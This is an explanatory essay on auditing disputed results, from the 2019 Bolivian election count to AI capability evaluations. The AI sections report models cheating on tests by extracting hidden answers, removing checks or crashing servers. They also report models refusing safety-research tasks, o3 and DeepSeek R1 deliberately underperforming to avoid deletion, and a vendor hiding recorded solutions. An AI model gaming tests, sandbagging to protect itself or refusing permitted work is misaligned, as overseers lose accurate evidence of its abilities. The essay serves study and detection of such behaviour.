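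Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, attribute the jump to the way Bolivia counts votes. Randomly chosen voters at each of 34,555 voting booths count the ballots and fill in a tally sheet. An operator sends a photograph of the sheet and its totals through an app. Staff at a central office then check the photographs in random order and add the totals to the preliminary count.

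Less educated citizens take slightly longer over the counting and paperwork, and they favoured Morales. In the busiest period, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of arrivals. Morales's share therefore rose steadily through the evening. Checking stopped for the night at 8:07 p.m., but tally sheets kept arriving. When staff resumed, they drew at random from a large pool of late sheets.

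A simplified example with 100 sheets shows why this produces a jump. Suppose Morales gets 10% on the first sheet to arrive and half a point more on each later one. If staff check the first 50 in order, the 50th gives Morales 34.5%. They then pause and pick the next sheet at random from the other 50, whose average is 47.25%. The expected share jumps by almost 13 points although nobody has changed a vote. (Idrobo and colleagues print 25% and 42.5% for this example, which do not follow from their assumptions.)

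The jump in the preliminary report was therefore real but predictable. The OAS's final report described a different jump, after 95% of the count, which came from an error in the analysis. Its analyst had smoothed the data by averaging neighbouring points separately on each side of that mark, so the averages near the mark used points from one side only. When a trend is rising, these averages are too low just before the mark and too high just after it. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared.

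The final report also described a sharp rise at the end of the slower official count. The report's analyst had sorted the time stamps alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came directly after 7:01 a.m. In chronological order, there was no sharp rise.

In 2024, Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover argued that local poll workers had falsified results, citing as part of their evidence a jump in Morales's lead after 95% of the tally sheets had arrived. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez replied in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024). They replaced each booth's votes with its votes from a 2016 referendum, which Escobari and Hoover had used as their honest comparison, and found a jump at the same point. The jump therefore reflects which booths reported late.

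Idrobo and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the election was clean. The OAS also alleged deliberate manipulation on other grounds, including a hidden computer server, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019). CEPR, a US think tank critical of the OAS, accepts in *Observing the Observers* that the audit found many real problems, but sees no evidence that they changed the outcome. Mebane (2019) used a statistical model of stolen and manufactured votes and concluded that fraudulent votes were not decisive.

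### How a risk-limiting audit works

All these tests look for fraud in the totals. A risk-limiting audit instead checks the recorded winner against a random sample of ballots. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) extends the method to elections in which voters rank candidates, and describes the aim as confirming the recorded winners by checking as few ballots as possible.

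Officials first need a trustworthy paper ballot from every voter, and a manifest that lists where the ballots are stored and how many each container holds. They then choose a risk limit, say 5%, which is the highest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that candidate actually lost. Next they draw ballots at random, ideally with dice thrown in public, so that nobody can predict which ballots to tamper with. They stop when the sample provides enough evidence under a rule fixed in advance. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election.

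Suppose the reported result is 60% for Ana and 40% for Ben. In the simplest version, called ballot polling, auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each ballot for Ana and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each ballot for Ben. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

After 100 ballots, they have 62 for Ana and 38 for Ben, and the score is

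1.2⁶² × 0.8³⁸ ≈ 16.9

This is below 20, so they draw another. It is for Ana, the score rises to 20.2, and the audit ends after 101 ballots.

If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally probable and average 1. If Ana lost, they average less than 1. In either case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by the same inequality that limits false flags in Turk and Polson's chess monitoring. Reading the 5% as the probability that a confirmed result is wrong would be another version of the prosecutor's fallacy.

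When the reported result is accurate, auditors check about 150 ballots on average in a 60–40 election and about 3,750 in a 52–48 election. These numbers are nearly the same for a large town as for a whole country.

Auditors need to check fewer ballots if the voting machines kept a record of each one, because they can compare the paper with the record. If a machine recorded a ballot marked for Ben as a vote for Ana, the record overstates Ana's margin over Ben by two votes. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) notes that auditors can handle a missing ballot by assuming whatever would be worst for the reported winner. Destroying inconvenient ballots therefore makes the result harder to confirm.

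The auditors don't need to know why a total is wrong, because the hand count restores Ben's missing votes whether a jammed scanner, a software bug or a hacker removed them. The audit can miss fraud that did not change the winner. It can also miss ballot stuffing, since the false ballots are in the box with the real ones. To catch ballot stuffing, officials must also compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote, and keep track of who handled the boxes.

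Audits also produced better evidence about 2020 than the statistical arguments did. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that compiled post-election audits from 856 jurisdictions in 27 states. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, and the errors did not systematically favour either candidate.

### Auditing an AI evaluation

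No standard version of this audit exists for AI tests, but the invented case shows how one could work. The audit would check the outcome of the developer's rule, which requires extra safeguards for version 2 if it solves at least 100 of the 200 tasks. Its official total is 82, so scoring errors could have made the decision wrong only if the grader rejected at least 18 correct solutions among the 118 failures.

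The developer's software would first save each transcript where neither staff nor models can edit it. It would also give an outside party a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A manifest would list every attempt that started, so that nobody could drop one unnoticed. If a failed attempt's transcript were missing, the reviewer would count that attempt as a success, which is the worst case for the claim that version 2 is below the threshold.

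After the sealing, the reviewer draws failed transcripts at random and has somebody outside the team re-score them. If 18 of the 118 were really successes, the chance that 17 random draws would include none of them is

(100/118) × (99/117) × … × (84/102) ≈ 4.8%

So if all 17 are genuine failures, the reviewer can confirm the outcome at a 5% risk limit. If any is not, it is simplest to re-score all 118. Mistakes among the 82 successes don't matter, since correcting them would only lower the score. A program can check 118 flags in seconds, so sampling is more useful for tests with thousands of transcripts or with human graders.

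If the grader rejected every flag with an underscore, as in the earlier example, up to 60 of the 118 failures would be grading errors. About half the draws would then expose the fault. The developer could correct the score and add the safeguards that afternoon, without knowing whether anyone had planted the bug.

Re-scoring can't reveal a fault that occurred before the model answered. If the software cut off the end of a prompt, the transcript shows a real failure at an impossible task. A second team should therefore rebuild the test from its written description and run version 2 again on its own machines. Unlike a recounted ballot, a model's answers vary between runs, so the comparison with elections is weaker here. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points, a second score of 45% would agree with the first, while 62% would mean that the two set-ups differ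 in some important way.

A transcript is also a less independent record than a paper ballot. A voter can check a paper ballot before casting it, and no software can change the marks afterwards. Software produces the transcript, sometimes on a system the model can access. Sealing a transcript does not protect it from earlier changes, so the logging has to run where the model cannot access it.

The most fundamental difference is that valid ballots determine who won, while transcripts are only evidence of what a model can do. If version 2 deliberately failed 40 tasks it could have solved, its transcripts would accurately record those failures. The re-scorer would confirm all of them, and a rerun would probably give about 41% again.

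## Unexpectedly high scores: leaked test data, cheating or real ability

Suppose the hypothetical developer tests version 3 six months later, and it solves 176 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 88%. Version 2 solved 41%, and the rise is far too large to be sampling error. Version 3 may be much better at breaking into computers, or it may have seen the answers or found a way to get the flags without breaking into anything. Under the developer's rule, a score this high requires extra safeguards. If the score is inflated, those safeguards may be unnecessary, but if someone wrongly dismisses it as a leak, the developer will release a dangerous model without them.

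### How test material reaches a model

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the defence each gets past, and argue that keeping a test private stops only one of them.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | A public benchmark ends up in the training data | Keep the test private |
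| Derivative | The document behind the question | A private medical test draws on published case reports | Trace the sources, or combine several in one question |
| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | The model must "predict" a discovery made before its training ended | Ask about things still unresolved at that date |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the questions | New word problems follow a familiar template | Change the names and numbers and compare scores |
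| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model finds a solution online or in a leftover file | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

The four types that arise through training can all occur without anyone intending them. Acquired contamination requires the model to act, but the model may simply come across the answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that models had found the solution to one hacking task in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident.

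The categories in the table are hard to apply consistently. Two coders from outside the design team used them to judge what 29 published evaluation documents disclosed. Their weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the variables, with a median of 0.21. A single coder who repeated the work agreed with their own first attempt at 0.84. The two coders mostly disagreed about whether a category applied to a document, and much less about what the document stated. The taxonomy is therefore a useful checklist of leaks to look for, but one reader's judgment that a developer has dealt with them is weak evidence.

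Test software can also pass answers to a model directly. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each, they asked whether answers could have leaked through training, retrieval during the test or the test software. They marked a route as closed only if they had complete evidence, and none of the 27 routes (three per set-up) met that standard. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the test software.

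It was easy to leave agents a way to look up answers online. The researchers ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. An agent with internet access could therefore have found answers, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

### Comparing published questions with new ones

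If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do better on the published questions than on equivalent new ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, turned this idea into an audit that needs only the model's right and wrong answers. They write two new versions of each question, keeping its numbers, facts and answer, and subtract the average score on the new versions from the score on the original. The difference has two parts:

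gap = effect of exposure + effect of rewording

A new version of a benchmark may be slightly harder or less natural than the original, in which case even a model that had never seen the benchmark would score lower on the new version. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions of the HellaSwag benchmark than on paraphrases.

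To estimate the effect of rewording, they apply the same procedure to a private bank of questions that nobody has published. They also assume that this effect differs between the bank and the benchmark by at most ρ points. Suppose a model's advantage on the published wording is between 4 and 12 points, the gap in the private bank is between 0 and 3 points, and ρ is 2. The effect of exposure is then somewhere between

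4 − 3 − 2 = −1 and 12 − 0 + 2 = 14 points

An apparent advantage of 8 points could therefore occur without contamination. The data don't determine ρ, so a positive result could come from either contamination or a mismatch between the two forms of the question.

A negative result is also weak evidence. The audit found no sign of exposure in five open models on two benchmarks, but its rule for claiming contamination would have flagged a planted 10-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time. A model that has learned an answer can also still give it when the question is reworded. Opoku and Banahene then deliberately trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit measures only the 6-point difference between these gains, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect (95%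 interval: 50% to 113%).

New questions avoid this problem. GSM1k is a set of school arithmetic problems written to match the older benchmark GSM8K. Accuracy fell by up to 8% from GSM8K to GSM1k for some families of models and barely changed for others. A drop may mean that a model was trained on the old questions or many similar ones, or that the new questions are harder than intended.

Yang and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by pairing tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other bug fixes from the same software projects that were similar in date, length and complexity. They gave two models the project's name and a description of the bug, but not the code, and asked which files needed changing. The researchers dropped almost half of the 199 pairs, mainly because a description gave away the file, and kept 100.

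GPT-4.1 named a correct file in 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% interval for that 10-point gap ran from −3 to 23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21. Both intervals include zero, so the study did not resolve its main hypothesis, that models do better on benchmark tasks. It had so few pairs that it probably would not have done so even if the hypothesis were true. The standard error was about 6.6 points, so the smallest gap the study had an 80% chance of detecting was almost 19 points.

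They also asked the models to reproduce the actual fixes. The scoring program reported that DeepSeek's model had done so twice, but human reviewers rejected both answers, so an audit of a suspicious score can also contain measurement errors.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, took nearly the opposite approach. They had one or more copies of a model rewrite each of 100 questions, deleting information and adding noise, and had another copy answer from the rewrites. Several models did better this way than when a single copy passed the question on as fully as possible. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments led the models to recall the benchmark. But the improvement could also come from extra work, because in many of these conditions the answering copy received several rewrites of a question instead of one, and a copy may partly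 solve a question while rewriting it.

### Question order and planted markers

Two other tests have a false positive rate that the investigator can calculate. Oren and colleagues (2024) use the order of the questions. Opoku and Banahene recommend their work to anyone seeking a positive finding. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the benchmark is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other. An investigator can shuffle the questions 999 times and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the shuffled versions and the original. For such a model, the published order would come first by chance once in 1,000 tests.

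This method requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many companies don't provide. It could also miss a model that saw the questions one by one on different websites and never learned their order. And the calculation fails if the author sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a model might find a sensible order more probable without having seen it.

Benchmark developers get the strongest evidence if they plant random markers before release, as in DyePack (Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In a simplified version, a developer adds ten questions that have no right answer, each with four options, and marks one option as correct at random. A model that has never seen the file can only guess, and should match about 2.5 of the ten on average. It would match seven or more about once in 285 tests, and all ten about once in a million. The developer knows these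 odds exactly because the marked answers were chosen at random, whereas Opoku and Banahene's audit depends on an assumption about how rewording affects difficulty.

Markers can't be added to a benchmark that is already public. A positive result also shows only that the file reached the training data, not how many points the model gained from it or whether anyone put it there on purpose.

Benchmarks sometimes contain markers by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1.

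OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the official solutions, so a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Google's model could do so from a task's ID alone.

Three competitors' models had all memorized the answers, which is good evidence of contamination but poor evidence of misconduct. The bugs and their fixes come from public software projects that many developers use for training, so this shared source is the obvious explanation. If only one company's model had memorized the answers, somebody might suspect that company.

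### Agents that cheat during the test

A model that has never seen the test can still get a high score by cheating, and evaluators then have to decide how to count the result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced this decision when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

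METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts. None of these choices is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability, while counting it as a success rewards a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

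The cheating rates that Hamin and Edelman report for CAISI's tests pool several models, which hides differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks or writing code to suit particular tests, and CAISI found no such case among the other four models. Those five cases make up 0.2% of all attempts and 1% of o4-mini's.

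The highest rate, 4.8%, came from CVE-Bench, where models crashed servers instead of exploiting a specified flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks were badly built.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag at least once on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and none guessed right. UK AISI also found attempted cheating in every model it analysed, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. A reviewer of an unexpectedly high score needs to know how often cheating succeeds, because failed attempts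 don't raise the score.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which they generally did, using coding tasks that models could only pass by cheating. UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability in its own tests and attributes differences in cheating largely to how developers train their models.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used AI reviewers because it had far too many transcripts for people to read. Three AI reviewers received each transcript, along with examples of what counts as cheating on that benchmark. Each rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5. Staff then confirmed every successful cheat by hand. They could not check for cheats the AI reviewers missed, so the reported cheating rates are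 lower bounds.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for cheating until staff gave them the intended solution. Clearer rules in the instructions to the tested models reduced false positives further.

CAISI had not originally told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online, or that they had to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench, so many of the cheats it counted may have broken no stated rule. Its definition of cheating also leaves out what the model understood, so the 4.8% does not measure how often models knowingly cheated. CAISI has since added both rules, so a model that now floods a CVE-Bench server with random data is at least violating an explicit instruction.

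Preventing cheating can also remove legitimate help. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but its hacking tests still allow software installation and some approved websites, because human hackers also consult documentation. CAISI mentions that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. After such a change, a reviewer should check the transcripts to see what the model had been using the internet for.

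### When a developer inflates the score

Contamination alone is weak evidence of a developer's intentions. Accusing a developer of deliberately inflating a score requires evidence that somebody knew the material contained test answers and chose to use it. The best-documented recent case involves OB-1, a coding agent from the company OpenBlock, and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench.

Terminal-Bench (2025) had already dealt with OB-1 in September 2025 because OpenBlock had changed the time limits. The company said it had not known this counted as cheating. It resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place.

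In March 2026, OB-1 was again in first place. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026) examined an archived copy of the software and reported that it contained recordings of successful runs on 48 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The agent was told to consult the matching recording before starting work. The software also added a random delay, so that a run took roughly as long as the original had.

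Developers have good reasons to record successful runs, as Monk Z acknowledges, and somebody could forget to remove the recordings before a release. But the delay can't raise a score, and its only apparent purpose is to make the run times look normal, so the delay is far more probable if somebody knew the recordings were illegitimate than if they had been left in by mistake.

Monk Z was testing a competing agent and so had an interest in the outcome, but Terminal-Bench confirmed that OB-1 contained encrypted solutions and removed it from the leaderboard. Both accounts describe something hidden, though in Monk Z's account the recordings were readable and a disguised setting selected them. According to Terminal-Bench, OpenBlock has since apologised publicly.

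OpenBlock Labs also stood to gain from a high score. In a text for investors, it cited an earlier second place on Terminal-Bench while describing its business opportunities. Motive alone is weak evidence of tampering, because nearly every company on a leaderboard benefits from a high rank.

Terminal-Bench treated two other cases more leniently. QuantFlow had uploaded the folder of tests for each task along with its agent. It said it did this by accident when adapting its internal testing code, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent had repeatedly downloaded solutions from the internet and copied them into its own notes. Terminal-Bench listed this as cheating and changed the scores of those runs to zero. All three agents had access to answers, but the only reported attempt to hide it was in OpenBlock's case.

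Selective reporting is harder to prove because every published number is accurate. Repeated runs of coding agents have shown standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. At that upper figure, running a benchmark five times and publishing only the best result raises the score by about 2 points on average. Choosing which benchmarks to publish can have a larger effect. Developers choose what to publish all the time, often for good reasons. For example, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding contamination there, and it published its evidence, which covered competitors' models as well as its own. To call an omission deliberate deception, an investigator would need the unpublished results and some record of why staff left them out, such as a plan that listed the benchmarks before anyone knew the scores.

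### When the ability is real

Sometimes a score rises because the test has improved. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that repairs to 28 Terminal-Bench tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). A rise shared by every agent is poor evidence against any one developer, because test repairs tend to help many agents and a cheat built into one agent helps only that agent. A public leak could also cause a shared rise.

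Models also improve quickly. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An evaluator who expected gradual progress would have found this suspicious.

The 80.3% score is probably somewhat inflated. The model passed about 587 of 731 tasks and failed 144. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks to be broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, but reviewers named this as the main fault in only about 69. The model must have passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as a requirement missing from the instructions. It may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the answer.

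Even so, most of the rise seems to be real. When Cursor cut off access to stored fixes and restricted the internet, Opus 4.8 Max still solved 73.0% of SWE-bench Pro, three times the best score eight months earlier. Memorised solutions could explain part of that score. But when OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for them in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

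The invented developer can test version 3 in a similar way. It replaces all 200 flags with new random strings, blocks internet access and runs the model again. Each old flag now works as a planted marker, since a model that submits one must have remembered it or found it somewhere. A remembered walkthrough would still help the model find the new flags, so the developer also adds tasks written after the model's training ended. The safeguards apply at 100 successes, so they would still apply if up to 76 of version 3's 176 successes (88%) turned out to be false.

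## Unexpectedly low scores: inability, poor testing or sandbagging

Breaking into a practice system without cheating shows that a model is able to do it, but failing shows much less, because many things besides a lack of ability cause failure. Version 2's 41% is therefore harder to interpret than version 3's 88%, even if a re-scorer has confirmed all 118 failures.

Version 2 may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a better prompt, more time or a different scaffold to use it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability, and a test that does this badly underestimates the model.

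A model may also score low because it refuses the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused some of the work. A grader that only checks whether the model submitted the correct flag would record a refusal as an ordinary failure.

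A model may fail because it misreads its instructions as a request to fail. Finally, the model may be sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is measured against the model's real ability, which may be unknown. Version 2 withheld 21 points if it could have solved 62% of the tasks, but none if 41% is its limit.

There is little evidence that models sandbag unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK AISI report, reports that models can sandbag when prompted, but that the institute had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. This is a reason to start with a low probability of sandbagging, though how low depends on whether anyone would have noticed spontaneous attempts.

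### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a test for patients who may be faking memory loss. The patient answers questions with two options each, and someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. On 100 questions, a guesser gets 35 or fewer right less than once in 500 tests. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly gave the same answers as they had without the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which option was correct, so its accuracy on physics questions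 whose answer was E rose by 33 percentage points.

Some of these models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When asked to pick the least likely option, Qwen-2.5-7B got only 2.4% right in economics. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise the right answers, but it is hard to tell from a score above chance whether a model is holding back.

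Llama's preference for two letters would have been a better warning sign than its score, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that a sophisticated model could also imitate a normal spread of letters. Neither sign helps with the invented hacking test, where guessing a flag almost never works, so no score can be below chance.

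### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to see whether investigators could catch sandbagging. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which of five tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

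The red team had trained two of the five models to underperform under certain conditions, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but two had odd habits that served as decoys. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model it knew to be honest.

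In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. It flagged the other sandbagger, Oak, but also flagged all three honest models, so in this small sample a flag was evidence of honesty.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. This was not a complete surprise. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes how staff there had already found that even Llama-3.1-8B could underperform subtly when told to.

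The investigators also suspected honest models. An AI reviewer took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign that it had calibrated its score to look unremarkable. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked like a bigger model. The blue team therefore expected it to do better and found its ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. A reviewer who expects version 2 to match version 1 could easily make the same mistake.

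The team also tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, hoping a sandbagger's score would jump. It correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on hacking after an 8-point rise. But some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Trying to get the models to incriminate themselves didn't help either, because the sandbaggers did so no more often than the honest models.

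Linear probes did better. A probe is a simple formula that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. The team recorded these numbers while a model played an honest character and then a dishonest one, and fitted weights that told the two apart:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the internal numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the model's internal state resembles the one it had when playing a dishonest character. Cedar had elevated scores on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also raised the score, and the probe for Oak did not work. The blue team never trusted its probes enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that probes' performance varies between models and that they generalise poorly across types of deception.

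### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For a given test, it repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a task. Training on one solved question should teach little to a model that can't do graduate-level science, but it might stop a capable model from holding back.

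The blue team identified Cedar as sandbagging because its scores rose strongly, roughly in proportion to how much it had been withholding. The team also cleared Maple, but it classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking or to train Yew at all. When the researchers trained Oak on a hacking demonstration after the game, its score rose by 35 points.

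The training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, which everyone knew to be honest, gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100%, because the opponent was predictable and the models could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

A rise after training shows that a model can do better than its first score, but not why it scored low at first. The size of the rise can also overstate how much the model was withholding. Oak gained 35 points on hacking, although it had been withholding only about 13.

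The demonstration also has to come from the right test. Cedar's hacking score rose 17 points after training on a science question, but Oak's barely moved when the researchers trained it on other subjects. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that Oak was bad at hacking. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not raise any scores, even though refusals almost disappeared.

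Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, adds that outside testers often lack the access this requires, and that good demonstrations to train on may not exist for open-ended work. It also argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

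The success with Cedar and Oak may not carry over to a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and hold back elsewhere. But it might also have to reason about when to hold back, which Cedar and Oak did not need to do, and investigators could find that reasoning in the transcript.

### Adding noise to a model

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. It randomly changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. These changes should normally make the model worse. But if something in the model is suppressing its performance, they may disrupt the suppression before they damage the underlying ability, in which case the score will rise.

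They added noise of increasing strength, ran the test each time and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The best score was the highest of about 500 runs (five random patterns at roughly 100 strengths each), so luck could push the ratio slightly above 1. The average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that the researchers had told or trained to underperform. A simple classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

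Some of these cases were easy to detect. A ratio of 10.3 is only possible if the original score was below 10%, and guessing on a four-option test gets about 25%, so that model would have looked suspicious even without the added noise.

In a harder case, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on 30 school maths problems, but it also read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of the problems. Two versions with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. The researchers warned that this was their only example of a model underperforming without being told to.

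After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 when the models were sandbagging and 1.04 when they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but it was smaller than the standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.08. If both sets of ratios follow a normal distribution, a ratio above 1.07 is only about 1.7 times as likely with sandbagging as without it. A reviewer who had put the odds of sandbagging at 1 to 10 would raise them to about 1 to 6 after seeing such a ratio.

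Taylor and colleagues suspect that adding noise partly detects poor elicitation, though their experiments don't settle this. Random changes could disrupt an unintended bad habit, such as stopping too early, as easily as deliberate underperformance. The honest models in the 2024 study had prompts that encouraged accurate answers, so they may have had few such habits to disrupt.

### Why DeepSeek R1 and o3 scored low

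The most worrying evidence of sandbagging comes from tests in which nobody told the model to do badly. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. During a chemistry test, OpenAI's o3 came across a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. On this account, o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion.

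Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026) built a similar test with arithmetic questions. They wrote in the prompt that the evaluators wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed or needed more training. According to a documentation file, however, any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its arithmetic knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 can score almost 100% on these questions, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. For o3, the figure was 31.6%.

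Together, the two statements often led R1 to conclude wrongly that the user wanted a low score. Kroiz and Singh tried to prevent this misunderstanding without telling the model to do well. In one version, they deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the section on consequences as for developers only. In the other, they moved that section into a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but models were not meant to see it.

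R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in the first version and 4.2% in the second, and o3's fell to 0%. A model trying to protect its knowledge of arithmetic should have kept scoring low, because the threat remained. Kroiz and Singh concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

A researcher from the earlier o3 study objected in the comments that someone who keeps changing a test can almost always find a version in which the bad behaviour stops, even with a model known to sandbag. The earlier study had instead varied the consequences of a high score. o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it only meant losing points or updating a spreadsheet. If o3 had just been confused about whether to do well, it should have been confused in the last two cases too.

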